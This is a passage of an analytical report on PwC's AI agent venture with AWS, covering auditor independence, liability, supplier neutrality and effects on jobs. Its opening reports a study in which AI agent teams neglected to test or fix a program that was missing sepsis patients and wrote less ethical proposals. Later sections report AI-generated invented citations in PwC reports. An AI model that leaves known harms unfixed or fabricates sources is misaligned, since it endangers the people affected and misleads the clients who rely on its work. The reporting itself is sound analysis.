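Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program. They were also less likely to fix it when they found that it was missing patients, often because the fault lay outside their own part. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The gap fell to four points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation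 worked less well for the news task.

Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program.

The researchers also had teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals for ten imaginary clients. Some requests were harmless, such as managing waste at a car plant, while others involved predatory lending or evading sanctions. Another AI model graded the proposals for ethics on a scale of one to seven. Teams using Claude Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, but more ethical ones once the researchers added an independent ethics lead. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the newer models.

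All the models in the study were Anthropic's, and the researchers deliberately gave the software tasks incompatible goals. Most business tasks are less extreme, though companies routinely ask for both lower costs and fewer errors. If one agent can handle a job, the client has good reason not to buy a team of agents.

### Have companies failed to reorganise?

PwC (2026) argues that isolated AI projects often produce no measurable value and that returns come from using AI across the whole company. Few companies do this. In its survey of chief executives, only 22% said their companies used AI to a large extent for generating demand, 20% for support services and 13% for fulfilling orders. In the 2025 agent survey, 42% of adopters were redesigning processes around their agents.

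PwC also found that chief executives who reported both higher revenue and lower costs were two to three times more likely to have built AI deeply into their products, sales and strategic decisions. In a separate analysis, companies that used AI widely in products and customer service had profit margins almost four percentage points higher than those that did not.

These comparisons can't show that wide use causes the profits. Suppose two companies try the same agent. It works well at the first, which has clean records, so that company extends it to ten departments. It fails at the second, which stops after one. A survey a year later would show better returns at the company with wider use, even if the nine extra departments added nothing. Profitable companies can also afford larger AI projects.

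Executives in the 2025 survey most often named cyber security and cost as their main challenges, at 34% each. Far fewer named organisational change (17%) or getting employees to use agents (14%). PwC called the most common answers "safe excuses" and said the real problems were those near the bottom of the list. PwC may be right, since managers do not always recognise their own resistance to change, but these answers are not evidence for its claim.

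The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who do not sell consulting, share part of PwC's view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on the technology's abilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which suggests that the agents themselves are limited too.

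### Or are the agents not ready?

The rival explanation is that agents still need too much supervision, and that companies lack the shared systems agents need to work across departments. In SiliconANGLE's *AWS and the economics of expertise* (2026), the analysts Dave Vellante and George Gilbert accept that agents already deliver value on self-contained tasks. But Gilbert says the infrastructure for complex work that crosses departments "doesn't yet exist".

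Gilbert thinks a company needs two connected models of its business. One contains the fixed rules and records, such as who may approve a payment. The other describes how experienced staff make decisions when the rules conflict or don't cover a case. Without the second, an agent in sales might promise a delivery date that warehouse staff know is impossible. AWS Context is an attempt to supply some of this knowledge.

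CrewAI's customers most often cited data that was not ready (35%), a shortage of skilled staff (33%) and the limits of the technology (27%) as barriers to wider use of AI agents. Better models would help with the last of these, but a company's staff would still have to correct data such as customer records.

### Evidence that separates the two explanations

One way to tell the explanations apart is to switch to a better model and keep everything else the same. Results should improve if the agents are the main obstacle, but hardly change if the organisation is.

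*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI can do. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the other group reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

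A better model was enough to speed up this work without any reorganisation. But METR's pilot covered a single technical task, and the participants did not have to wait for a lawyer's approval or search for records in another department. In a large company, those delays might take up most of the time, and a faster agent would do little to shorten them.

PwC's follow-up survey gives some support to the organisational explanation. Models improved between late 2025 and mid-2026, yet the share of companies with gains from AI did not clearly rise. Companies may just need more than eight months to put a new model to work, though that delay is also partly an organisational problem.

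The agent teams provide cleaner evidence that organisation matters. Srinivasan and colleagues kept the model the same, changed only who was responsible for what, and got very different results. But a company is much harder to rearrange than eight programmer agents, and the researchers measured safety, not profit.

A client of the Intelligent Cloud Group could run a better test than any of these if it has many similar offices. It would divide them at random into four sets and change the workflow, the agent, both or neither. The savings might look like this (the figures are invented):

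| | Old workflow | Redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|
| **No agent** | 0% | 8% |
| **Agent** | 3% | 20% |

In this example, the agent saves 3% alone and the redesign saves 8% alone, but together they save 20%, nine points more than the sum. PwC assumes that the two reinforce each other in this way. If the offices with both changes saved only 9%, the client would have done almost as well by redesigning the work without buying the agent.

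Until someone publishes such a test, the most plausible answer is that the payoff depends on the job. Agents are good enough for many short tasks with clear rules and reliable data, so a company that gets nothing from them on such tasks probably has a problem with its workflow or its records. On long and open-ended work, even the best agents still make mistakes that only a skilled person would notice, so companies will have to pay for checking however they reorganise. The range of tasks agents can handle is growing quickly, so a client with a three-year contract should retest the tasks that agents failed at the start, perhaps every six months.

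### Does outside help raise the success rate?

There is little good evidence on whether companies do better with a consultancy or supplier than on their own. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from MIT's NANDA project, found that AI projects with outside partners reached regular use about twice as often as those that companies built themselves.

That result is weaker evidence for the Intelligent Cloud Group than it seems. The report drew on interviews and a fairly small survey, and the outside partners it counted included software suppliers as well as consultancies. Buying a finished product is usually easier than building one, with or without a consultant. Companies that hire partners may also have larger budgets and stronger support from their directors. A system in regular use can still lose money, particularly after the client pays the partner's fee.

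Suppose outside help raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%, and a successful project is worth $1 million to the client. The help then adds $300,000 in expected value. It is worth buying for $200,000, but if the fee is $500,000, the client would do better to try alone or wait until agents improve.

PwC could provide better evidence by publishing results for all of the group's projects, including those clients abandon. In the meantime, a prospective client can ask PwC how many agent projects it started in 2024 and 2025, how many are still in regular use, and whether it can put them in touch with a client whose project failed.

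## Can clients rely on PwC's advice and work?

A client can probably rely on PwC to build a well-defined system on AWS. The client should be more careful about PwC's advice on which supplier to choose, because PwC has commercial ties to many of the companies it might recommend. PwC can't do much of the group's work for companies whose accounts it audits. In July 2026, researchers found invented sources in several reports that one of PwC's firms had published.

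### Is PwC's advice neutral?

Suppose a bank asks PwC where to run its agents. AWS would cost $2 million a year and Google Cloud $1.8 million for an equally good service, but AWS offers to pay $700,000 of PwC's fee for the first project. (These figures are invented.)

Over three years, the bank would pay $5.3 million with AWS and $5.4 million with Google, so PwC could honestly recommend AWS. But from the fourth year, AWS would cost $200,000 a year more. If moving to Google cost $1 million, the bank would need five years to recover that, so it would probably stay with AWS. After six years with AWS it would have paid $11.3 million, which is $500,000 more than if it had chosen Google at the start.

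Most of the cost of moving is labour. Engineers have to replace AWS's tools, reconnect the old software and repeat the tests. The EU's Data Act is due to ban cloud providers' switching charges from January 2027, but a German client would still have to pay for this work.

Consultants tend to recommend what they know how to build, even if AWS pays them nothing. That can be good for the client, since an experienced AWS team may make fewer mistakes on AWS than on a slightly cheaper cloud.

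PwC's best reply is that it also works with AWS's rivals. The Google Cloud investment that Roy reported, for example, gives PwC a reason to recommend Google to some clients. But PwC still earns less if the client picks a supplier outside PwC's alliances, builds the agent with its own staff or decides it doesn't need one. The Intelligent Cloud Group also exists to sell work on AWS, so a client that starts with the group has nearly chosen AWS already.

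PwC's agent OS solves part of the problem, because a company that uses it could replace one supplier's agent and keep the rest. Hayes and colleagues also promised support for more platforms. But a workflow that uses AWS's document reader and search service won't run on Google Cloud until engineers replace both. The company would also depend on PwC for agent OS itself.

AWS can reply that clients can easily change models on Bedrock, but they pay AWS whichever model they choose.

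A client can protect itself by choosing the cloud before hiring anyone to build on it. The bank in the example could pay an adviser with no supplier alliances $50,000 to compare the two clouds over six years. If the adviser noticed the problem, the bank would save $500,000.

### Why PwC can't build everything for companies it audits

Investors rely on a company's auditor to be impartial. If PwC built an agent that approves a company's invoices and then audited the company, its auditors would be judging their own colleagues' work. They might be reluctant to report that the agent had been approving the wrong amounts.

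The main American rule is Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. Under the general standard in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt its impartiality. The rule also lists specific things that an auditor may not do, and four of them matter here:

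- It may not have a direct business relationship with an audit client, or a material indirect one. It may still provide professional services to the client or buy its products as an ordinary customer.
- It may not design or run systems that produce important information for the client's financial statements. There is an exception if it is reasonable to conclude that the audit won't examine the results.
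- It may not act as the client's management, which includes making decisions or continuously monitoring something for the client. This ban has no such exception.
- It may not charge an audit client a fee that depends on results, such as a share of the savings.

For a listed American company that PwC audits, the likely results are as follows:

| Project | Could the group do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
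| Build the invoice agent described earlier | No | Its decisions go into the accounts |
| Run a bank's payment systems | No | PwC would be operating a financial system |
| Run agents that watch a factory for safety problems | Probably not | Continuous monitoring is a management function |
| Advise on a customer service chatbot | Perhaps, for a fixed fee | The client's audit committee would have to approve it |

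The SEC counts an audit firm's associated firms abroad as part of the firm, so PwC can't avoid the ban by having its Indian firm build a system for a company that its American firm audits.

In the European Union, the 2014 Audit Regulation sets similar limits for "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Their auditors may not help manage these clients or design their financial technology systems. Fees for permitted extra services cannot exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. The United Kingdom's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) is stricter. It publishes a short list of services that auditors may sell to such companies and bans the rest. This would rule out most of the group's work for those clients, even if it had nothing to do with the accounts.

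These rules exclude some of the group's most attractive potential clients. PwC's long-standing audit clients have included JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Johnson & Johnson, Merck and ExxonMobil, all in industries the group is targeting. PwC could still sell them some advice, but not the full service of redesigning, building and running a system that feeds their accounts.

A company that hires the group also gives up PwC as a possible future auditor. A multinational usually needs one of the Big Four to audit it. If it has to replace its current auditor while PwC runs its payment systems, only two of the four remain, and either might have its own conflict. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that the chair of one company's audit committee recently complained that independence restrictions left the company with no choice of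 auditor.

In 2019 PwC paid $7.9 million to settle SEC charges that it had broken these rules, as The Dig's *Auditor independence* recounts. The SEC found that PwC had made decisions about the design of software for an audit client's financial reporting, which is close to what the group will do for its clients. PwC neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Who audits Amazon and Norfolk Southern?

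EY has audited Amazon since 1996. Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) confirms that EY will also audit the 2026 accounts. If PwC were Amazon's auditor, a three-year agreement to sell services with AWS would almost certainly be a banned business relationship.

EY has this problem because it audits Amazon. It can buy computing from AWS like any other customer, but it can't set up a group like the Intelligent Cloud Group with AWS. Amazon paid EY about $59.3 million for 2025, only $300,000 of it for services unrelated to the audit. EY also audits Google's parent company, and Deloitte audits Microsoft, so the rules help explain which consultancy works with which cloud provider.

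Shareholders of Norfolk Southern, the group's one named client, approved KPMG as the railway's auditor for 2026, according to a copy of the company's filing on Boardroom Alpha. PwC isn't the auditor, so it can build and run the railway's financial systems. The proposed merger with Union Pacific probably wouldn't change this, because Deloitte has long audited Union Pacific.

An auditor's independence is harder to judge when the chain of suppliers is longer. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, told The Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that complications arise when an audit firm's business partner uses one of the firm's audit clients to deliver a service. For example, PwC has long audited Nvidia, and AWS rents out Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's part in a typical project is probably too small and indirect to matter, but PwC would have a more serious problem if it and AWS built a product around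 Nvidia's agent software.

The American rules may change because of alliances like these. Hohl has suggested that the rules may need to change to cover business relationships involving AI, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q4 2025* (2026). In May 2026 he called the separate independence rules of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, America's audit regulator, "not really necessary".

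The Dig, a newsletter whose author once worked on independence compliance at PwC, calls this deregulation for the benefit of the Big Four. It points out that Hohl and the head of the watchdog are both retired EY partners. It also notes that the large audit firms promote AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for their audits while selling the same companies' tools to advisory clients.

Hohl denies wanting weaker rules. Ho quotes him saying in June that "nothing could be further from the truth". The SEC plans to update its guidance first and won't propose a new rule before 2027, according to CAQ's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). The group's first clients should therefore plan on the current rules, though these could change before a three-year contract ends.

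### The reports with invented sources

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. The OECD incident record *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) dates the case to 29 July 2026.

GPTZero's investigators used one program to search online for each source the reports cited and another to estimate whether AI had written the text. They also compared claims in the reports with the sources cited for them. They counted a source as fake only if it had errors typical of AI, such as a made-up title or authors, and ignored spelling mistakes and dead links. GPTZero says the search program catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but it also flags some real sources that it can't find online.

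GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* gives these results:

| Report | Fake sources | A claim that its source did not support |
|---|---|---|
| *Transforming Governance* | 2 | Four countries' governments use a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse |
| *Shaping the GCC Mobility Landscape* | 1 | China has 13 million public charging points (the source gives 3.58 million) |
| *Building a Cyber-Resilient eMobility Ecosystem* | 1 | A statistic about 60% of American electric car owners |
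| *Agentic AI – The New Frontier in GenAI* | 0 | A 73% figure from a survey that the cited article doesn't mention |

News reports, including Dina's, said that all four contained invented sources. GPTZero itself counted only three that did, although all four contained claims that their sources didn't support.

The claims about Citizen Pulse are the most serious. PwC Middle East described it as a framework for governments to analyse feedback from citizens, and named Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia as users. For Denmark it cited the government's main website for citizens, which doesn't mention the framework. For the United States it cited a press release that mentions neither Citizen Pulse nor the two agencies that supposedly used it. PwC Australia did run surveys called Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, but GPTZero found no connection between them and the framework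 in the report.

AI probably caused many of the errors. One web address in the cyber security report contained a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. GPTZero's detector put the chance that AI had written all of *Transforming Governance* at 84%, but this is weaker evidence, because detectors can be wrong and people can invent facts too. The Decoder's *PwC has allegedly published AI-generated reports containing false or fabricated sources* leaves open whether this is "really an AI problem". The cause hardly matters to a client, because someone at PwC should have opened the sources before publication.

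GPTZero profits from stories like this one and ended its article by advertising its software. But anyone can check most of its examples, and according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*, the Financial Times verified the findings first.

According to International Accounting Bulletin's *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*, PwC Middle East told the newspaper that it takes accuracy seriously and "is updating a limited number of supporting citations". PwC also said it has quality control processes that employees should follow, according to ThePrint. Updating citations is too narrow a response, because if Denmark doesn't use Citizen Pulse, PwC has to withdraw the claim that it does.

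PwC's rivals have made similar mistakes. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in which only five of 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. GPTZero has also found invented citations at Deloitte and EY, and later investigated Accenture. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of a A$440,000 government fee after outsiders found invented references in its report. This case is the most relevant to clients because the government had paid for the work.

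PwC's four reports were free marketing material, and PwC Middle East is outside the group's launch countries, so the reports are weak evidence about the quality of PwC's engineering. But they show that at least one PwC firm failed to do a simple check, and that having a written quality process does not guarantee that anyone follows it.

### PwC's safeguards for AI

PwC has described much stronger controls in its audit business. *PwC puts guardrails on AI in audit with human oversight* (Cohn, September 2026) covers the firm's efforts to control AI as it uses more of it. In *Experience beyond numbers*, PwC promises safeguards "at every step", with professionals directing, supervising and reviewing the work. PwC Australia says everyone in its audit business has to take training on the new tools.

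In CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit*, PwC executive Panson describes how the firm builds and checks its audit agents. PwC builds the agents itself and controls the data they use. Each tool goes through a governance review and many pilots before release. Afterwards, PwC measures the tool's performance every day and records what it did, because the same question can produce different answers. Panson said PwC now sees fewer invented facts.

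These are sensible controls, and daily measurement could catch a fault that a yearly review would miss. But PwC would be more convincing if it published some of the error rates.

Regulators give PwC a strong reason to be careful in audits. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the FRC published what it called the world's first guidance from a regulator on generative AI and agents in audits. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* explains that the audit firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for an audit's quality, whatever tools they use. Consulting has no equivalent inspection system, so the group's clients have to get similar protection from their contracts.

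The group's clients will also have to satisfy their own auditors. In October 2026, the American accountants' institute (AICPA) advised auditors to find out early how much a company relies on AI in its financial reporting (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). If PwC runs an invoice agent for a company that KPMG audits, KPMG will probably want to see how the agent makes decisions and who checks them. A client that can't provide records of this may have to pay for extra audit work.

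### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

Suppose AWS hosts an agent, PwC runs it, and another company makes the AI model. The agent sends $400,000 to a fraudster. The accounts of the deal contain no contract terms for the group's clients, so any view of who would be liable has to rest on general law and suppliers' usual terms.

When an AI agent makes a mistake, the client usually has to deal with the people harmed. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was only about C$800 and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but a bank would have trouble persuading a judge that it wasn't responsible for its AI agent's mistakes.

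Financial regulators take the same approach. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties when it outsources its technology. A German bank would still have to answer to its regulator if a payment system it had outsourced to PwC failed.

Suppliers can sometimes also be liable to people who are not their clients. In 2024, an American judge let a job applicant continue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, but did not rule that it had discriminated.

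After paying for the harm, the client can try to recover the money from its suppliers. That depends on what went wrong:

| Cause of the wrong payment | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| PwC set the approval limit at $20,000 instead of $2,000 | PwC, up to the limit in its contract |
| The model misread a blurred invoice | The client, unless PwC had promised a certain accuracy |
| AWS's permission service failed to block a forbidden payment | The client for most of it, because AWS limits its liability |
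| The client's staff approved false bank details | The client |

The second case is likely to cause the most disputes. AI models are known to make mistakes sometimes, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that any supplier broke its contract. The client would have to show that PwC should have caught the error, for example because PwC had skipped an agreed test.

A contract can limit how much a client recovers even when the supplier is clearly at fault. AWS's standard customer agreement has long limited its liability to roughly what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. If the client paid $60,000, it could recover only that much from AWS. If PwC's contract had a limit of $300,000 and both firms were at fault, the client would recover at most $360,000 of a $400,000 loss. It would be even less likely to recover money from the model's maker, whose terms usually exclude this kind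 of loss.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive won't help clients much. From 9 December 2026, it covers software, including AI, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not companies for payments to the wrong supplier.

### What a client could ask for in its contract

Large clients can negotiate, particularly with a new group that needs successful examples. A client could ask PwC to:

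- disclose any money or other benefit it receives from AWS or another supplier in connection with the project, and price at least one alternative;
- confirm that no PwC firm audits the client or its parent company, and help to move the work elsewhere if that changes;
- hand over the agent's instructions, business rules, test cases and records in formats that another supplier can use, and move one small workflow during the first year to prove that this works;
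- name the person who checks each report or major recommendation, including its sources;
- take responsibility for the whole system, including AWS's service and the AI model, so that the client can make one claim against PwC instead of three against different companies;
- accept a higher liability limit for wrong payments and data leaks than for delays;
- report serious errors within 24 hours, and give the client's auditor access to the agent's records.

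PwC will charge more for some of these terms, especially for taking responsibility for a model that it doesn't control. A client might sensibly decline to pay for them when the agent drafts internal reports. If the agent can send $400,000 to a stranger, the client would also learn from PwC's quote how much PwC trusts its own system.

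## What does the deal mean for jobs?

The deal will probably reduce junior hiring at PwC and its clients before it leads to many layoffs. PwC was already planning to hire fewer graduates in the United States, partly because of AI, but also because fewer people are leaving and some work is moving abroad. The client employees most at risk are those who process documents and answer routine questions.

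### Fewer juniors at PwC

PwC's US chief executive, Paul Griggs, said in August 2026 that the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists, according to Stan's *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (2026). Dina links this change to the AWS deal, under which PwC is also expanding its team of AI engineers.

The American plans became public in 2025, when an internal presentation leaked. Entrepreneur's *A Big 4 Firm Is Cutting Back on Entry-Level Hiring* gives the presentation's overall targets, and SightsIn Plus (2025) gives its targets for audit. The British figures come from Fortune (2025) and Harris-Davison's *PwC chief* (2026).

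| Entry-level hiring | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US, tax and assurance | 3,242 in the year to June 2025 | 2,197 planned for the 2028 financial year |
| US, audit only | 1,676 in the year to June 2025 | 1,015 planned for the 2028 financial year |
| UK, all businesses | 1,500 in 2024 | 1,300 in 2025 and about the same in 2026 |

Audit hiring is due to fall by 39%, and hiring in the rest of tax and assurance by about 25%. The targets don't include consultants, who are the most likely to work for the Intelligent Cloud Group, but Management Consulted's *PwC Entry-Level Recruiting To Slow* predicts a similar decline in consulting hiring.

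PwC has also cut existing jobs. In September 2024, it planned to lay off 1,800 people in the United States, about 2.4% of its staff there, according to Consulting.us. It cut about 1,500 more in May 2025. Entrepreneur's *Big Four Firm PwC Is Struggling to Find ‘Hundreds of Engineers’* reported that PwC's global workforce shrank by more than 5,600 in a year, to fewer than 365,000 people. PwC also dropped a 2021 target to hire 100,000 people over five years, according to TechFinitive's *AI hits jobs for consultants, graduates*.

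Engineers are the exception to PwC's hiring cuts. Its global chairman, Mohamed Kande, said the network wanted "hundreds and hundreds" of them and could not find them. In January 2026 PwC created a career track for engineers that runs from intern to partner, according to Bloomberg Tax's *PwC Elevates Engineer Roles as AI Dominates Big Four Agenda* (2026). But several hundred engineers worldwide would not make up for the 1,045 places PwC plans to cut from its yearly American intake, and few accounting graduates could take the engineering jobs without retraining.

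### How much of this is because of AI?

PwC's leaders give different answers. The American presentation listed AI, the transfer of work to cheaper countries and fewer employees leaving as causes. Kande said AI might reduce graduate hiring but had not caused the recent job cuts, according to Accountancy Today's *PwC chair says AI may reshape graduate hiring as firm shifts strategy*. Accounting Today's *PwC consultants brace for big bonus cuts in Switzerland amid AI* (2026) reported that PwC plans to halve bonuses there as it looks for savings in response to AI.

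Marco Amitrano, who runs PwC in the UK, wrote in 2025 that AI was "reshaping roles", but blamed the smaller intake on a slowdown in investment, hiring and deals. In October 2026 he told an interviewer that it was not valid at all to say AI would reduce the number of young people PwC hires. He expects graduate recruitment across the industry to rise again. The flat British intake fits his view better than the American plans do.

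Weak demand is clearly one reason for job cuts in Amitrano's part of the network, which reports its British and Middle Eastern results together. That part cut more than 4,000 staff, almost 12%, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK revenues slide for first time in more than a decade* (2026). Business Quarter's *PwC group revenue falls three per cent* (2026) reported that revenue fell about 15% in the Middle East, where there was a war, but rose about 2% in the UK. Consulting revenue across the two regions fell by around 10%, and a firm would cut jobs after a year like that even without AI.

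Low attrition can also reduce hiring sharply. Suppose a firm has 10,000 juniors and 20% leave each year, so it hires 2,000 to replace them. If only 15% leave, it needs to hire 1,500, a quarter fewer, to keep the same number of juniors. Fortune (2025) reported that PwC blamed "historically low attrition" and market changes for its layoffs in May 2025, which followed a hiring spree.

AI could then reduce the remaining places further. If agents let the same firm manage with 3% fewer juniors each year, it would need 300 fewer recruits, a fifth of the 1,500. A small drop in the amount of work for juniors can therefore cut graduate hiring by a much larger percentage.

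### The joint venture in India

The consulting joint venture that PwC's US and Indian firms announced in September 2026 will have 40,000 employees, according to Business Today's *PwC India and US to form JV with 40,000 employees on board* (2026). Most of them presumably work for the two firms already, so this isn't a plan to create 40,000 jobs.

Business Standard reported that Sanjeev Krishan, who chairs PwC India, will run the venture. The US firm will apparently have a slight majority. Bar & Bench's *JSA acts on PwC India* gives the shares as 51.1% for the US firm and 49.9% for the Indian one, but these add up to 101%, so at least one figure is wrong.

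*PwC US and PwC India form new JV to combine advisory operations* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the venture will run managed services on a larger scale and serve clients in India, the United States and elsewhere. India is also one of the Intelligent Cloud Group's five launch countries. PwC could therefore have consultants in New York redesign a bank's work while a team in India builds the agents and monitors them overnight. PwC has not announced this, but TBR's *PwC India Moves From a Growth Market Story* describes Indian staff as a larger base for delivering work to PwC's clients worldwide.

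The venture includes PwC US's "acceleration centres" in India, which already handle tasks that American associates might otherwise do. PwC has other centres in Argentina and the Philippines. In the UK, Amitrano said the firm would move work abroad "where it makes sense", People Matters reported.

The effects of AI and offshoring are hard to separate because offshoring a task can make it easier to automate. Once a team has written down every step of a task so that someone in India can do it, an agent can follow many of the same instructions. Offshoring may therefore protect Indian jobs for only a few years. India could still gain if PwC sends it more design and engineering work, but the people who now process forms there won't all become engineers.

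### Who will learn to check the agents?

Junior accountants and consultants have usually learned by doing simple tasks many times. Someone who has matched 500 invoices by hand knows what a normal one looks like and may notice when an agent matches one to the wrong purchase order. If agents do the matching, the next group of juniors won't get that practice, but PwC will still need people who can spot the agents' mistakes.

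The shortage would appear only after several years. If 40% of new auditors stayed long enough to become managers, the 2025 American intake of 1,676 would produce about 670 managers, but the planned intake of 1,015 would produce only about 406. PwC would have to keep 66% of the smaller group to get the same number. It may need fewer managers if agents improve enough, but it is deciding how many people to train before it knows whether they will.

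PwC wants junior staff to take on harder work sooner. Jenn Kosar, its AI assurance leader, expects new hires to be doing what managers do today within three years. Entry-level consultants can also now start in 13 of the firm's American offices, down from 72, according to a summary of Business Insider's *Corporate America is grappling with how to train junior employees on AI*. Fast Company reported that Yolanda Seals-Coffield, PwC US's chief people officer, said the aim was to bring people together for their first couple of years, after which they could move elsewhere.

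Training is changing in the UK too. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that all of the Big Four have recently overhauled their graduate programmes or are doing so now, and that they put more weight on "human skills". Fortune reported that PwC UK gives graduates "resilience" training in their first six months to help them handle criticism and office politics.

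That won't help a junior find a mistake, though it may help them tell a client about one. The Business Insider summary warns that automating repetitive tasks could deprive new hires of experience that builds lasting competence. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a similar argument in August 2025, when he called replacing junior staff with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard" and asked who would have learned anything ten years later. But Amazon, which owns AWS, announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026.

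PwC could have juniors do some cases by hand before they see the agent's answer. At $50 an hour, four hours a week for 50 weeks would cost $10,000 a year per person, or about $10 million for 1,015 auditors. PwC can afford that, but clients are unlikely to pay for work that an agent can do in seconds. Under hourly billing, clients paid for much of this practice without thinking of it as training.

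Clients also benefit from the training when they hire people who leave PwC. Ward-Brennan notes that the Big Four train many graduates who go on to work at companies without such programmes. A smaller intake at PwC will eventually leave those companies with fewer experienced accountants to hire, just when they need people to supervise their own AI agents.

PwC has criticised other companies for neglecting training. According to *'Engine room' workers being left behind, says PwC* (Woollacott, 2026), PwC found that companies concentrate on their front-runners and don't give most staff the skills they need. The Intelligent Cloud Group's clients could hold PwC to the same standard by making training for affected staff part of the project.

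### Which jobs at clients are most exposed?

The accounts of the deal include no forecast of job cuts at clients and no promise to avoid them. PwC's stated aim is "measurable business results", which a client could achieve by using the time it saves to do more work or to employ fewer people. AWS's figures for the unnamed pharmaceutical client mentioned earlier show a saving equal to the work of about 100 full-time staff, but not what happened to those staff.

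The most exposed tasks in the group's first industries are those where the information is already on a computer, the rules are fairly clear and someone can check the answer cheaply. This table applies that test:

| Industry | More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals and life sciences | Sorting complaints, drafting routine safety reports | Laboratory work, deciding whether a drug is safe |
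| Healthcare | Billing, insurance forms, booking appointments | Nursing, surgery, examining patients |
| Banking and capital markets | Payment disputes, identity checks, routine customer questions | Negotiating large loans, investigating new kinds of fraud |
| Energy, utilities and resources | Billing questions, processing meter data | Repairing power lines, inspecting plants |

Many jobs include tasks from both columns. A nurse who spends a quarter of each shift on paperwork could gain time for patients, but someone who processes insurance forms all day has little other work to move to.

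A client can cut many jobs without dismissing anyone. Suppose a bank has 200 people handling payment disputes and 15% leave each year. It would normally hire about 60 replacements over two years. If agents reduce the work by 25%, the bank needs only 150 people. Without replacements, the department would shrink to about 144 in two years, so the bank could hire six people instead of 60. This would mostly hurt people who would have applied for the other 54 jobs.

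If the agents reduced the work by 40%, the bank would need 120 people and would have about 24 too many after two years. Some banks already outsource this kind of work to companies in India or the Philippines. They could buy less of it, and the lost jobs would not appear in their own headcount.

### Norfolk Southern and its unions

Neither Norfolk Southern nor its unions appear to have commented publicly on what PwC's work will mean for jobs. Separately, BMWED, the main union for track maintenance workers, has opposed American railways' attempts to replace some human track inspections with automated ones.

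Union Pacific has promised that union members will keep their jobs if its merger with Norfolk Southern goes ahead. The promise would protect train crews and track workers better than managers and other office staff who don't belong to a union. If PwC's agents do office work, the promise wouldn't cover some of the people most affected.

### What research has found

The best-known evidence of harm to young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. They used records from ADP, a payroll company, covering millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same jobs.

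Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same company, so problems affecting a whole company can't easily explain the gap. The result also held when they left out technology companies and computing jobs. But they can't fully rule out other changes that affected junior office workers in particular, such as the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom.

PwC wants more engineers, but engineering is one of the jobs where AI has taken over many of the tasks that beginners used to do. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, which should concern PwC's future recruits.

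*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard University, compares companies instead of occupations. It uses CVs and job advertisements from about 285,000 American companies and counts a company as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to bring AI into its work. After six quarters, junior employment at adopters was almost 8% lower relative to other companies, mainly because adopters hired fewer people. One would expect a similar result at the group's clients, although companies that advertise for AI specialists may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

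Studies of all workers find much smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects of more than about 2% on pay or hours. Workers who used AI chatbots saved only around 3% of their time, which would rarely be enough to remove a job.

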